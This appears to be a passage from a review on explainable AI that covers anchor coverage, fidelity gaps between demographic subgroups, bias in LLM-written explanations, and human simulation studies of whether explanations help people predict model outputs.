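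Shorter rules usually apply to more documents, but not always. For classifiers that add up word weights, Lopardo and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the algorithm picks words in order of their weight times a factor that is larger for rarer words. So if two words have equal weight, it picks the rarer one, and the rule covers fewer documents. When the model is confident, several short rules may meet the threshold. The code then picks one at random, as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) note in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, so an explanation's measured reach can depend partly on chance.

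### Which inputs to count

Coverage and precision depend on the distribution D as well as on the rule and the model. In the table below, the rule is always "income of at least 40", and half the self-employed applicants in the sample have enough savings.

| Self-employed share of the sampled applicants who meet the rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% |

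The first row could describe a tester who starts from the employee's application and changes the employment type in only one sample out of twenty. Anchors would accept the income rule even at a threshold of 0.95, and the reader would not learn that employment type matters.

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the features in the rule fixed and took all the others from a single row of a validation dataset. This preserves realistic combinations of features, such as employment type and savings. Realistic changes are harder to make to text and images. For text, they replaced words outside the rule with similar words of the same grammatical type. The default code instead replaces each such word, with probability ½, with a meaningless placeholder, which produces sentences unlike anything a person would write. For images, they pasted another picture over everything the rule didn't fix,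 which they concede is quite unrealistic. A precision of 95% on such inputs may not hold for real ones.

Coverage raises a similar problem, because Yu and colleagues define it as the share of altered versions of one input that satisfy the rule. Their average coverage of 0.10 for Llama 3 means that, on average, a rule applied to a tenth of the altered versions of one review, not to a tenth of all reviews. If a tester replaces each word with probability ½, a rule that requires four particular words has a coverage of (½)⁴, or about 6%, however common those words are. The coverage of 0.12 in the restaurant example is easier to interpret because Lopardo and colleagues counted real reviews.

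### What a single explanation can reveal

People who receive an explanation usually cannot run the model, so they can only use the explanation to rule out some of the ways the model might behave. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalised this idea in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They assume the recipient knows that the model belongs to a class of functions F, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Learning the prediction for a case x₀ narrows F to F_predict, the functions that give the same prediction for x₀. Learning the explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the functions for which the explanation is also valid.

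Ruling out a few odd functions is not enough for an explanation to count as informative. The remaining class must also be less flexible, as measured by its Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

To calculate the complexity Rₙ(F) of a set of functions F, one draws n random inputs xᵢ, labels each with σᵢ = +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the function in F that best fits those labels. Rₙ(F) is the average quality of this best fit. An explanation is informative if Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict), which means it excludes some patterns of behaviour on other inputs.

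The results depend on what the reader already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Not informative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope of the output at x₀) | A smooth function | A smooth function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
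| Anchor with precision below 1 | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | A tree of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or a smooth function | A tree of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or a smooth function |

SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn input almost never shares an exact value with x₀. A deep enough tree can therefore give any outputs on a sample of other inputs and still produce the same SHAP values at x₀. This is surprising because SHAP tests the model on inputs far from x₀.

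Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals avoid the problem because they establish how the model behaves on a whole region. If the nearest input with a different outcome is at distance r, the outcome is the same for every input closer than r. In practice, counterfactual methods search for a nearby input without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, so the outcome may also differ for closer inputs. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could instead disclose that a model is simple, or state a radius within which its explanations change only slowly. They doubt that local explanations are suitable for audits without such additional information.

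The theory assumes that the explanations are exact and that inputs have a probability density. The second assumption excludes categorical inputs such as employment type, so the theorems do not strictly apply to the loan model. The theorems concern a single explanation, but Günther and colleagues argue that adding more uninformative explanations does not help. This is consistent with the case of the reader who learned nothing from ten more employees.

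Günther and colleagues' standard seems too strict for imperfect anchors. A rule with 99% precision counts as uninformative about deep trees, yet someone who applies it to a random covered case will be right 99% of the time. The definition depends on which behaviours remain possible on a finite sample, not on how common the exceptions are. But this strictness is appropriate for a small subgroup, since all the exceptions may fall within it. Günther and colleagues recognise that their criterion gives only a yes or no, and want to measure how much information an explanation carries.

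### Explanations shared by a region

Instead of explaining one case and then measuring how far the explanation reaches, one can look for a group of cases that share an explanation. Amoukou and Brunel take this approach with R-LOCO, short for "regional leave out covariates" (covariates are features). It has five steps:

1. Train one model on all the features and, for each feature j, another model without that feature.
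2. For each case, calculate how much worse the prediction becomes without feature j: Δⱼ = V(f(x), y) − V(f₋ⱼ(x), y). Here y is the output to predict and V is a score for accuracy, such as one minus the squared error divided by the variance of y.
3. Describe each case by its list of Δ values, and cluster cases with similar lists.
4. Assign a new case to the cluster whose members are closest to it in the original features.
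5. Report the cluster's average Δⱼ as the importance of feature j for every member.

In the loan example, y would be the loan model's decision. A second model that isn't given applicants' savings could still predict the decisions for employees perfectly. For self-employed applicants above the income threshold, it could do no better than predict a 50% chance of approval. Savings would have no importance for employees but be clearly important for this subgroup, so the two groups would tend to fall into different clusters.

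Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on artificial functions for which they knew the relevant features. The simplest returns X1 + X2 when X6 is at most 0, and X3 + X4 otherwise. For each case they counted how many of the relevant features a method ranked at the top, leaving out the features that define the regions. The table gives the averages over 50 runs.

| Method | Linear regions | Regions with curved terms | Regions with interactions |
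|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions supplied | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| The same method with clusters based on the original features | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| One global explanation for all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

SHAP did worse than using the same explanation for every case, and LIME was hardly better. The test somewhat favours R-LOCO, because the functions consist of sharply separated regions. The gap between the first two rows also shows how much the results depend on finding the right clusters, especially when features interact.

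On two real datasets, Amoukou and Brunel set to zero the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. R-LOCO beat all the alternatives on diabetes data. On California housing data, it was best at finding the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better at finding the next ones. Setting features to zero can create unrealistic inputs, so these results are weaker evidence than the artificial tests.

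The variation of the Δ values within a cluster is a measure of reach, because the less they vary, the better the average describes individual members. On the simplest function, this variation was 0.002 for R-LOCO and 0.012 for clusters based on the original features. Amoukou and Brunel also trained a small decision tree to predict which cluster a case belonged to. Its first split was at X6 = 0, the true boundary, so in this case the clusters corresponded to a subgroup that people could name.

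If a cluster lies entirely within one region of a piecewise linear function, the importance of a feature that doesn't help define the regions depends only on that region. If the cluster includes cases from other regions, the error is proportional to their share. R-LOCO can also miss a boundary. For example, if a function returns X2 when X1 is at least 0 and −X2 otherwise, the squared errors are the same on both sides, so R-LOCO cannot separate the two groups even though X2 has opposite effects in them. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed difference between the two models' predictions, which an auditor would need to find a feature that helps one group and harms another.

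### Explanations that recur in new samples

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measure reach by checking whether the same explanations recur across images. They start from a "behaviour", a subgroup that people define by the true label and the model's prediction, such as all the images of trucks that a classifier mistakes for cars. For each image they look for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when they erase all other concepts from the network's internal representation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that changes the prediction when erased.

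To calculate their generalisability score, they randomly divide a behaviour's images into two disjoint halves and list the K most frequent explanations in each. If T₁ and T₂ are the two lists, then:

Generalisability@K = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₁ ∪ T₂|

The score is 1 if the lists contain the same explanations and 0 if they share none. If each list has five explanations and they share four, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. Canizales and colleagues tested K from 1 to 5 on three kinds of image classifier and found that the most frequent explanations usually recurred. With thousands of possible explanations, such overlap is very unlikely to happen by chance.

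Longer explanations score lower because two sets of concepts count as different even if they differ by a single concept. For images of lakes or sea that one classifier labelled as forest, the most widely applicable explanations included "smoke, rat, duck" and "fog, rat, duck". These count as unrelated, although they share two of their three concepts. The number of possible sets also grows quickly with length. A vocabulary of 300 concepts gives 44,850 pairs but about 4.5 million sets of three. A low score for long explanations can therefore reflect the strict matching as much as a real difference between the two halves.

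An explanation can score highly and still fail for part of a behaviour. Random halves contain roughly the same mix of cases, so both lists will reflect the majority. If someone split the loan model's 540 approvals this way, "income of at least 40, and employee" would probably top both lists, for a score of 1 at K = 1, even though it applies to none of the 60 self-employed people who were approved. An explanation can also recur without being sensible, as the rats and ducks illustrate.

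Canizales and colleagues therefore also measured coverage, the share of a behaviour's images to which an explanation applies. In the four behaviours they examined most closely, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one of their methods for erasing concepts. A few explanations applied to many images, while many others applied to only a few each. An analyst should look for unusual subgroups among these less common explanations.

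### The trade-off between reach, accuracy and length

Adding a condition to a rule cannot widen its coverage. It usually raises precision because the search picks conditions that do so, but other conditions can lower it. For example, adding "self-employed" to the income rule lowers precision from 90% to 50%. Longer rules are also harder to use, because the reader must remember and check every condition. The faster algorithm of Yu and colleagues kept precision almost unchanged for Llama 3, but its rules had 5.4 conditions on average instead of 4.3, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. In the vision models, explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones.

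This trade-off puts small subgroups at a disadvantage. A precise rule for the self-employed needs three conditions, namely being self-employed, an income of at least 40 and savings of at least 10. It covers only 6% of all applicants, so it looks worse than the income rule, which has one condition and covers 60%. But it covers 30% of the 200 self-employed applicants and is right about all those it covers. Anyone interested in a subgroup should therefore calculate coverage and precision within it, which would also reveal the fidelity gap between employees and the self-employed.

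Several short rules can together cover more cases than any one of them without losing precision, as the two loan anchors do. The reader then has to work out which rule applies to a new case, and sometimes none does. The two anchors account for every approval but explain none of the 460 rejections.

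## Are explanations equally accurate for every subgroup?

Fidelity, like precision, is an average over inputs, so it can be high overall but low for one subgroup. Suppose someone explains the loan model with a surrogate whose only rule is to approve anyone with an income of at least 40. The surrogate disagrees with the model only on the 60 self-employed applicants who have enough income but too little savings.

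| Group | Applicants | Surrogate agrees with the model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| Self-employed | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proposed two measures of such fidelity gaps. Let F be the fidelity on all inputs, Fⱼ the fidelity on group j and G the number of groups. Then:

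maximum gap from the average = max over j of (F − Fⱼ)

mean gap among subgroups = 2 / (G(G − 1)) × Σ over pairs j < k of |Fⱼ − Fₖ|

The first measure is how much the average overstates fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity. In the loan example, it is 94 − 70 = 24 percentage points. The second is the average difference over all pairs of groups. The loan example has only one pair, so the second measure is 100 − 70 = 30 points. With three groups at 100%, 90% and 70%, the differences would be 10, 30 and 20 points, and their mean would be 20 points.

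With two groups, the first measure equals the second multiplied by the better-served group's share of the inputs (here 0.8 × 30 = 24). The first measure is therefore small when the badly served group is the majority, because that group pulls the average down towards its level. With many groups, one badly served group can make the first measure large but have less effect on the second.

### Gaps in four tabular datasets

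Balagopalan and colleagues trained two models on each of four datasets: a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and a neural network. They explained both with two local methods, LIME and SHAP, and two global surrogates. One surrogate was a small decision tree and the other a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The largest gaps for LIME came from the neural networks:

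| Dataset | The model predicts | Groups | Maximum gap from the average (points) | Mean gap among subgroups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex (2) | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Law school | Passing the bar exam | Race (5) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care | Death in the unit | Sex (2) | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | Reoffending | Race (2) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

LIME's average fidelity was above 85% in every case, so the averages did not reveal the problem in the law school data. Balagopalan and colleagues summarise their results as gaps of up to 7% between subgroups, and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. The 7% figure is hard to reconcile with the 20.6 points for Adult. The two Adult figures also imply that the sex with the worse explanations made up about two thirds of the people tested. As Balagopalan and colleagues note, the group with the worst explanations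 is not always the minority.

The global surrogates' fidelity was up to 13.5 points lower for the worst-served group than on average, again in the law school data. Balagopalan and colleagues also used AUROC, the probability that a surrogate gives a higher score to a random input the model labels positive than to a random input the model labels negative. The largest AUROC gap was 8.1 points, for a decision tree that imitated the logistic regression on intensive care data.

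SHAP had no accuracy gaps between subgroups when it used the same features as the model. Additive completeness guarantees this result, because the prediction implied by SHAP's attributions always matches the model's prediction for the explained case. When the explanations used fewer features, as is common in practice, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

For both local methods, the test compares each explanation with the model only at the case it explains. A gap of zero therefore means that each person's explanation fits that person's own prediction, but it doesn't show whether the explanation fits anyone else in the group. The results for global surrogates are more relevant to generalising, since one surrogate has to work for every member.

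### What a gap can hide from an auditor

The loan model approves 60% of employees (480 of 800) and 30% of the self-employed (60 of 200). The one-rule surrogate approves 60% of each group. An auditor who studied only the surrogate would conclude that the model approves both groups at the same rate.

Balagopalan and colleagues proved that this follows from an identity. B(x) is the model's prediction and E(x) is the surrogate's, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The surrogate's average error on a group is the mean of E(x) − B(x) over that group. The difference between the two groups' approval rates under the surrogate, minus the difference under the model, equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors on the two groups. Here the average error is 0 for employees and +0.3 for the self-employed, so the model's 30-point disparity does not appear in the surrogate's predictions.

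These errors can cancel when they go in opposite directions. A surrogate that approved 30 self-employed applicants the model rejected, and rejected another 30 the model approved, would have the same 70% fidelity for that group but would match the model's approval rate exactly. An auditor interested in approval rates therefore needs the signed error, while someone who wants to predict individual decisions needs the fidelity.

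### Stability, consistency and sparsity

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared groups on four qualities of feature attributions:

- Fidelity is whether an explanation picks out the features that matter. Their main test adds a little random noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five. A large change in the prediction means that the explanation missed something.
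- Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.
- Consistency is how little it changes when the method explains the same input again.
- Sparsity is how few features receive more than a negligible attribution.

They applied six methods to logistic regressions and neural networks trained on data about credit, school performance and reoffending. Of 162 combinations of method, model, dataset and measure, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference between the two sexes or two racial groups. Chance alone would produce about 8 at the usual 5% threshold. Each test compared only five averages per group, so it could have missed real differences.

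Dai and colleagues conclude that disparities are more likely when the model is complex and non-linear. The noise test supports this only moderately. Seven of its eleven significant disparities came from neural networks and four from logistic regressions, and the gaps tended to be wider for the neural networks. Disparities in sparsity were split about evenly between the two types of model.

SHAP showed significant disparities in 30% of its combinations and LIME in 11%, the reverse of their ranking in Balagopalan and colleagues' main test. The two results are compatible because attributions can add up to the right output even when they are assigned to the wrong features. A "fidelity gap" therefore means little unless the kind of fidelity is specified.

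According to Dai and colleagues, a disparity in fidelity or consistency always indicates a problem with the explanation method, while one in stability or sparsity may reflect the model. In the loan model, for example, an accurate rule for the self-employed needs one more condition, savings, than a rule for employees, so making the two rules equally short would mean leaving savings out. A surrogate that disagrees with the model is wrong whatever the reason, so a disparity in fidelity is a problem with the method, but this doesn't explain why the method fails more for one group than another.

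### Does the gap come from the model, the data or the method?

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether unfair models cause the gaps. They retrained the neural network for the law school data alongside a second network that predicted each applicant's race from the first network's predictions, and they penalised the first network when the second was correct. The difference between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions fell from 14 to 9 points. For the decision tree that explained the network, the mean gap in accuracy fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in AUROC rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

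They also tested whether the gaps depend on features that reveal group membership. In the intensive care data, they kept only ten features, which carried almost no information about sex. The global surrogates' accuracy gaps fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, which suggests that features revealing sex contribute to the gaps. AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained for trees, perhaps because the model now predicted death for only about 3% of patients, which makes AUROC unreliable. The same test failed on the law school data because the remaining features were so uninformative that every model gave everyone the same prediction.

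Simulated data allow a cleaner test, because the researcher can change one property at a time. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, generated 20,000 cases with a group attribute, two other features and an outcome, then explained models of these data with LIME. The largest gaps all occurred with neural networks:

| Property of the data | Largest mean gap among subgroups (points) |
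|---|---|
| A feature is related to the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |
| The training data omit part of one group's range | 4.5 |
| One group is rare in the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

The first row resembles the loan model, in which savings matter only for the self-employed. The disadvantaged group's rarity had little effect on the gap. When the model did not receive the group attribute, the gap was 0.19 points whether the group made up 5% or 50% of the training data.

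The fidelity gap was 27.6 points when the network did not receive the group attribute and 5.9 points when it did. For logistic regressions, the gap stayed below 1 point. Logistic regression was presumably easy for LIME to approximate because it had failed to learn the difference between the groups. A model can therefore have a small fidelity gap and still perform badly for one group.

Some of these patterns reversed on the real Adult data. Leaving out sex reduced the neural network's mean gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points instead of increasing it, and leaving out nationality also reduced the gap. Real datasets combine several of the simulated properties, and nobody can vary them separately. The size of the gap also depends on the set-up. Balagopalan and colleagues had found a gap of 20.6 points with the same dataset and explanation method but a different neural network. So although the simulations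 show that properties of the data can produce gaps, they don't show which property produced the gap in a particular real dataset.

If the explanation method were the main cause, a better method should remove the gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues tried two remedies. For LIME, they fitted a local surrogate, then fitted a second one that gave more weight to the sampled inputs the first got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but the reduction was statistically significant only for Adult, at a lenient threshold of 10%. For decision trees, they repeated examples from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This made little difference on most datasets and substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on intensive care data.

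### Gender and text models

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that the explanation methods themselves cause differences in accuracy between subgroups. The researchers applied six feature attribution methods to five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, that classified short texts. Many of the texts came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". The tests included versions of the deletion and preservation checks, and measures of the explanations' complexity and sensitivity to small changes in the input.

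Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female texts. In 54.8% of all combinations, the difference was both significant and at least a fifth of a standard deviation. Across the six methods, this second share ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for a variant that multiplies its attributions by the input.

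Dhaini and colleagues then trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on only the paired sentences, which contain no imbalance between the sexes. More than 80% of the runs still showed significant disparities. They conclude that biased training data cannot be the only cause, and that the explanation methods contribute.

The first conclusion is sound but the second is less secure, because a model can treat two groups differently even after training on balanced data. In this experiment, a model could identify the gender in every sentence correctly by answering "female" if it finds a female word and "male" otherwise. Deleting "she" would then change the prediction, but deleting "he" would not. The deletion check would give explanations of female sentences a better score, even if the attributions described the model correctly in both cases. Dhaini and colleagues also found that, for a given model, different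 methods often favoured the same gender. They took this as a sign that the model influences the direction of the disparity more than the method does.

The disparities were less frequent in tasks where gender had less influence, such as predicting reoffending. The 72.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often explanations would differ in applications where gender is a minor feature.

### When a language model writes the explanation

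Errors can also enter when a language model puts an explanation into words. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models turn SHAP attributions into prose for people who had received an unfavourable decision about credit, employment or education. They sampled 100 people from each of four datasets and checked whether each text gave the correct feature values, order of importance and sign, meaning whether a feature had helped or hurt the person.

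Sign accuracy ranged from 71% for GPT-4o mini to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most sign errors were plausible falsehoods, in which the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In a dataset of Saudi employees, for example, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases because people tend to assume that longer experience is better.

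This error depended on the feature value, not the person's sex, but 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37% of women and 70% of men. If experience was the most important feature in all these cases, this mistake accounts for about 26 points of the 33-point gap.

Van den Bulck and colleagues also changed only the label, to separate its effect from that of the rest of the profile. Explanations for young employees had the same problem as those for women, with 34% of signs correct compared with 67% for older employees. When the prompt described the young employees as older, accuracy barely changed, from 34% to 32%. Hiding such attributes therefore does not fix this kind of error. It also made GPT-4o mini invent more feature values, and the accuracy of the values it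 gave for women fell from 96% to 84%.

The two most expensive models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no significant disparities in accuracy because they made few errors. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. The texts were limited to 250 words, and those with this disclaimer mentioned fewer other features. This disparity did come from the race label, since it disappeared when the prompt left out race.

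Van den Bulck and colleagues measured accuracy against the SHAP attributions, so a text could be scored as fully accurate while repeating SHAP's errors about the model. Accuracy is even harder to measure when a language model justifies its own decision, because there is no separate attribution to compare with. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the quality of such justifications varies with the demographic group of the person concerned, but it relies on an indirect indicator of whether they reflect the model's actual reasoning.

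### Equal accuracy and equal understanding

Equal fidelity is not the only possible standard of fairness. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, define an explanation method as fair if people who are alike in every respect relevant to the task receive the same distribution of explanations, whatever their protected group:

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

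Here E(X) is the explanation, X_rel the relevant features, and A the protected attribute, while a and b are any two values of A. They present existing measures of explanation fairness as partial tests of this condition.

The condition can conflict with equal fidelity. Suppose employment type is the protected attribute in the loan example. The one-rule surrogate meets the condition because it gives the same explanation to an employee and a self-employed person with the same income and savings, but its fidelity is 100% for one group and 70% for the other. Accurate explanations would fail the condition, since only the self-employed person's explanation would include savings. When a model treats two groups differently, explanations cannot be both accurate and identical, and requiring identical ones would hide the difference from the people it affects.

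Popoola and Sheppard also require that all groups be equally able to understand, contest and act on explanations, and say that no current measure captures this. None of the studies above asked people to predict the model's output, whether for one other case, a subgroup or all inputs. Balagopalan and colleagues came closest. They simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction about a law school applicant and an explanation of it. They set average fidelity at 85% and varied the maximum gap between a group's fidelity and the average from 0 to 15 points. Larger gaps led to larger differences in decision accuracy between men and women. With 60,000 applicants a year, they estimate that more than 200 would receive a wrong decision because of the gap. But they took the officer's probability of deciding correctly from earlier experiments on a different task, so the simulation assumes rather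 than tests how people respond to inaccurate explanations.

A fidelity gap limits what people can learn from an explanation alone. Someone who applies the one-rule surrogate exactly as written will correctly predict the model's decision for 70% of self-employed applicants. A reader could do better if they already suspect that lenders want savings from the self-employed, or worse if they misunderstand the rule. Closing the gap would raise the limit but wouldn't ensure that readers reach it. If the surrogate included the savings requirement, its fidelity would be 100% for both groups, but a reader who overlooked that requirement would still be right for only 70% of self-employed applicants.

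## Do explanations of single predictions help people predict others?

Researchers sometimes find that explanations of single predictions help people predict a model's other outputs, but about as often they find no clear gain. They test what people learn from explanations through simulation experiments, in which participants study some of a model's predictions and then predict its output for other inputs.

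### How a simulation experiment works

*ConSim* (2025) divides such an experiment into three phases:

1. Participants learn what the task is, and sometimes receive a global explanation of the model.
2. They study examples with the model's predictions. Some participants also get a local explanation of each prediction.
3. They predict the model's output for new inputs without seeing its predictions.

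An answer is correct if it matches the model's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. If the loan model rejects someone who would have repaid, the correct answer is "reject".

People can learn a good deal from examples alone, so the experiment needs a condition without explanations. The gain from explanations is then:

gain = P(correct | learned with explanations) − P(correct | learned without them)

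If people are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 percentage points. The 80% alone would not show whether the explanations had helped.

Forward and counterfactual simulation test different skills. In a forward test of the loan model, a participant might study 16 applicants with explanations and then predict the decision for a 17th. The participant has to remember the explanations and work out which of the 16 reasons apply to the new applicant. In a counterfactual test, the participant might see that the model approved the employee with an income of 50 and savings of 5, with the explanation "approved because your income is at least 40", and then predict what the model would do if this person were self-employed. The explanation stays in view, but the participant has to judge whether it still applies after the change (it doesn't, since the model would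 reject them). In both tests, participants predict the decision for one case at a time, never for a whole subgroup.

Some researchers use "counterfactual simulation" for a different task, finding a change that alters the prediction. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested 340 people on both this task and forward simulation, using global explanations. Participants were less accurate at finding changes than at predicting outputs.

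### How a visible explanation gives away the answer

Many explanations contain the prediction they explain. LIME's output includes a predicted probability, and attributions with additive completeness sum to the model's output once the baseline is added. Someone who can see the attributions during the test can add them up and get the right answer without learning anything about the model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of an "explanation" that merely encodes the predicted class. Participants who saw it during the test would get a perfect score.

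Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) measured this effect in *CoAX*. They assigned each of 335 people to one of three datasets and gave them signed attributions, unsigned importance scores or no explanations. Everyone practised on ten cases per session. Those given explanations then predicted the model's output for new cases, some with the explanations in view and some without. The table shows average accuracy for the group given signed attributions and the group given no explanations.

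| Dataset | Attributions visible during the test | Attributions during practice only | No explanations at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 95% | 57% | 58% |
| Adult income | 86% | 80% | 68% |
| Wine quality | 84% | 67% | 61% |

On the forest data, the measured gain was 37 points when the attributions stayed on screen, but there was no gain when they were hidden. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that people who had practised with explanations generally did better afterwards than those who had not. However, when they tested each dataset separately, only one of the six comparisons was significant, the one for unsigned importance scores on the wine data.

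Their analysis of how people reasoned helps explain the drop. When people could see signed attributions, everyone's answers best fitted a strategy of adding them up, apart from those who seemed to answer at random. When the attributions were removed, between 32% and 65% still tried to estimate the contributions from memory and add them. The rest looked at a few features instead, as people without explanations did.

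In a counterfactual test, leaving the explanation on screen is less likely to give away the answer, because it explains the prediction for the original input, which participants already know. They still have to work out the prediction for the edited input, provided the edits change the prediction often enough that participants can't just repeat the original one.

### Small gains on text and tabular data

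Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from the Adult data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. There were five explanation conditions:

- LIME, with weights for five features.
- Anchors.
- A decision boundary explanation, which changes the input step by step until the prediction changes.
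- A prototype explanation, which shows the most similar of a set of learned examples, along with the features that made it similar. It comes from a separate neural network that classifies inputs by their closest prototype.
- A combination of all four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and the true labels, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They could not consult the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for edited versions of up to 32 inputs, first without and then with explanations of the model's predictions for the original inputs.

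Hase and Bansal also made sure that guessing the true label would not help. The model got half the test inputs in each class wrong, and half of the edits left its prediction unchanged.

The table shows the gains in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The text and tabular columns combine both kinds of test, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
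|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

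Only the two gains in bold, for LIME on tabular data and for prototypes in counterfactual tests, were statistically significant. With 20 estimates, chance would produce about one such result, and neither gain would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. But the intervals are so wide that most of the other methods could also have a gain of 10 points. The data consist of 2,166 answers from 39 tests, some of which participants didn't finish. There were about four tests for each combination of dataset and explanation.

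Colin and colleagues object that everyone in this experiment saw the examples without explanations first and with explanations second. People may do better the second time because they have had more practice. That would make the gains look too large, so the objection casts more doubt on the two positive results than on the others.

Prototypes helped in counterfactual tests but not in forward tests. Hase and Bansal suggest that such explanations may be useful only when people can see them next to the new input. Some participants also said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples.

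In one of their failures, an anchor explained a positive prediction for a film review by the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and didn't indicate what the model would predict. The prediction became negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were correct after explanations. In a more successful case, the edit kept the words "funny" and "moment", which LIME had identified as positive, and swapped the only important negative word for a similar one. With LIME or prototypes, 5 of 6 answers were correct, up from 3 of 6.

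### Images: knowing where the model looks

Colin and colleagues used a separate group of people for each condition, so practice cannot explain the gains. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of 723, about 30 per condition in each image task. Six groups per task saw attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a method rates as important to the prediction. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of visually striking areas, produced without reference to the model, to control for the possibility that any map makes people pay more attention.

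Each participant went through three rounds, with five training images and seven test images per round. They could look back at the training images during the test, which reduced the load on memory, but saw no maps for the test images. Colin and colleagues measured usefulness as a ratio:

Utility-K = P(correct after K training images with maps) / P(correct after K training images without maps)

They combined the ratios for K = 5, 10 and 15 into a single score, where 1 means no benefit. A ratio exaggerates gains from a low starting point, so an increase from 50% to 60% gives 1.2, while one from 80% to 90% gives 1.125. The accuracies below are averages over the three rounds.

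| Images | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy with the best maps | Best utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% | 1.34 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 85% | 1.13 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, worked best on this task, and two other methods also gave significant gains. Three methods gave significant gains in the leaf task, but only SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image, helped significantly in both tasks. No method helped in the fox task, where the model misclassified half of the images.

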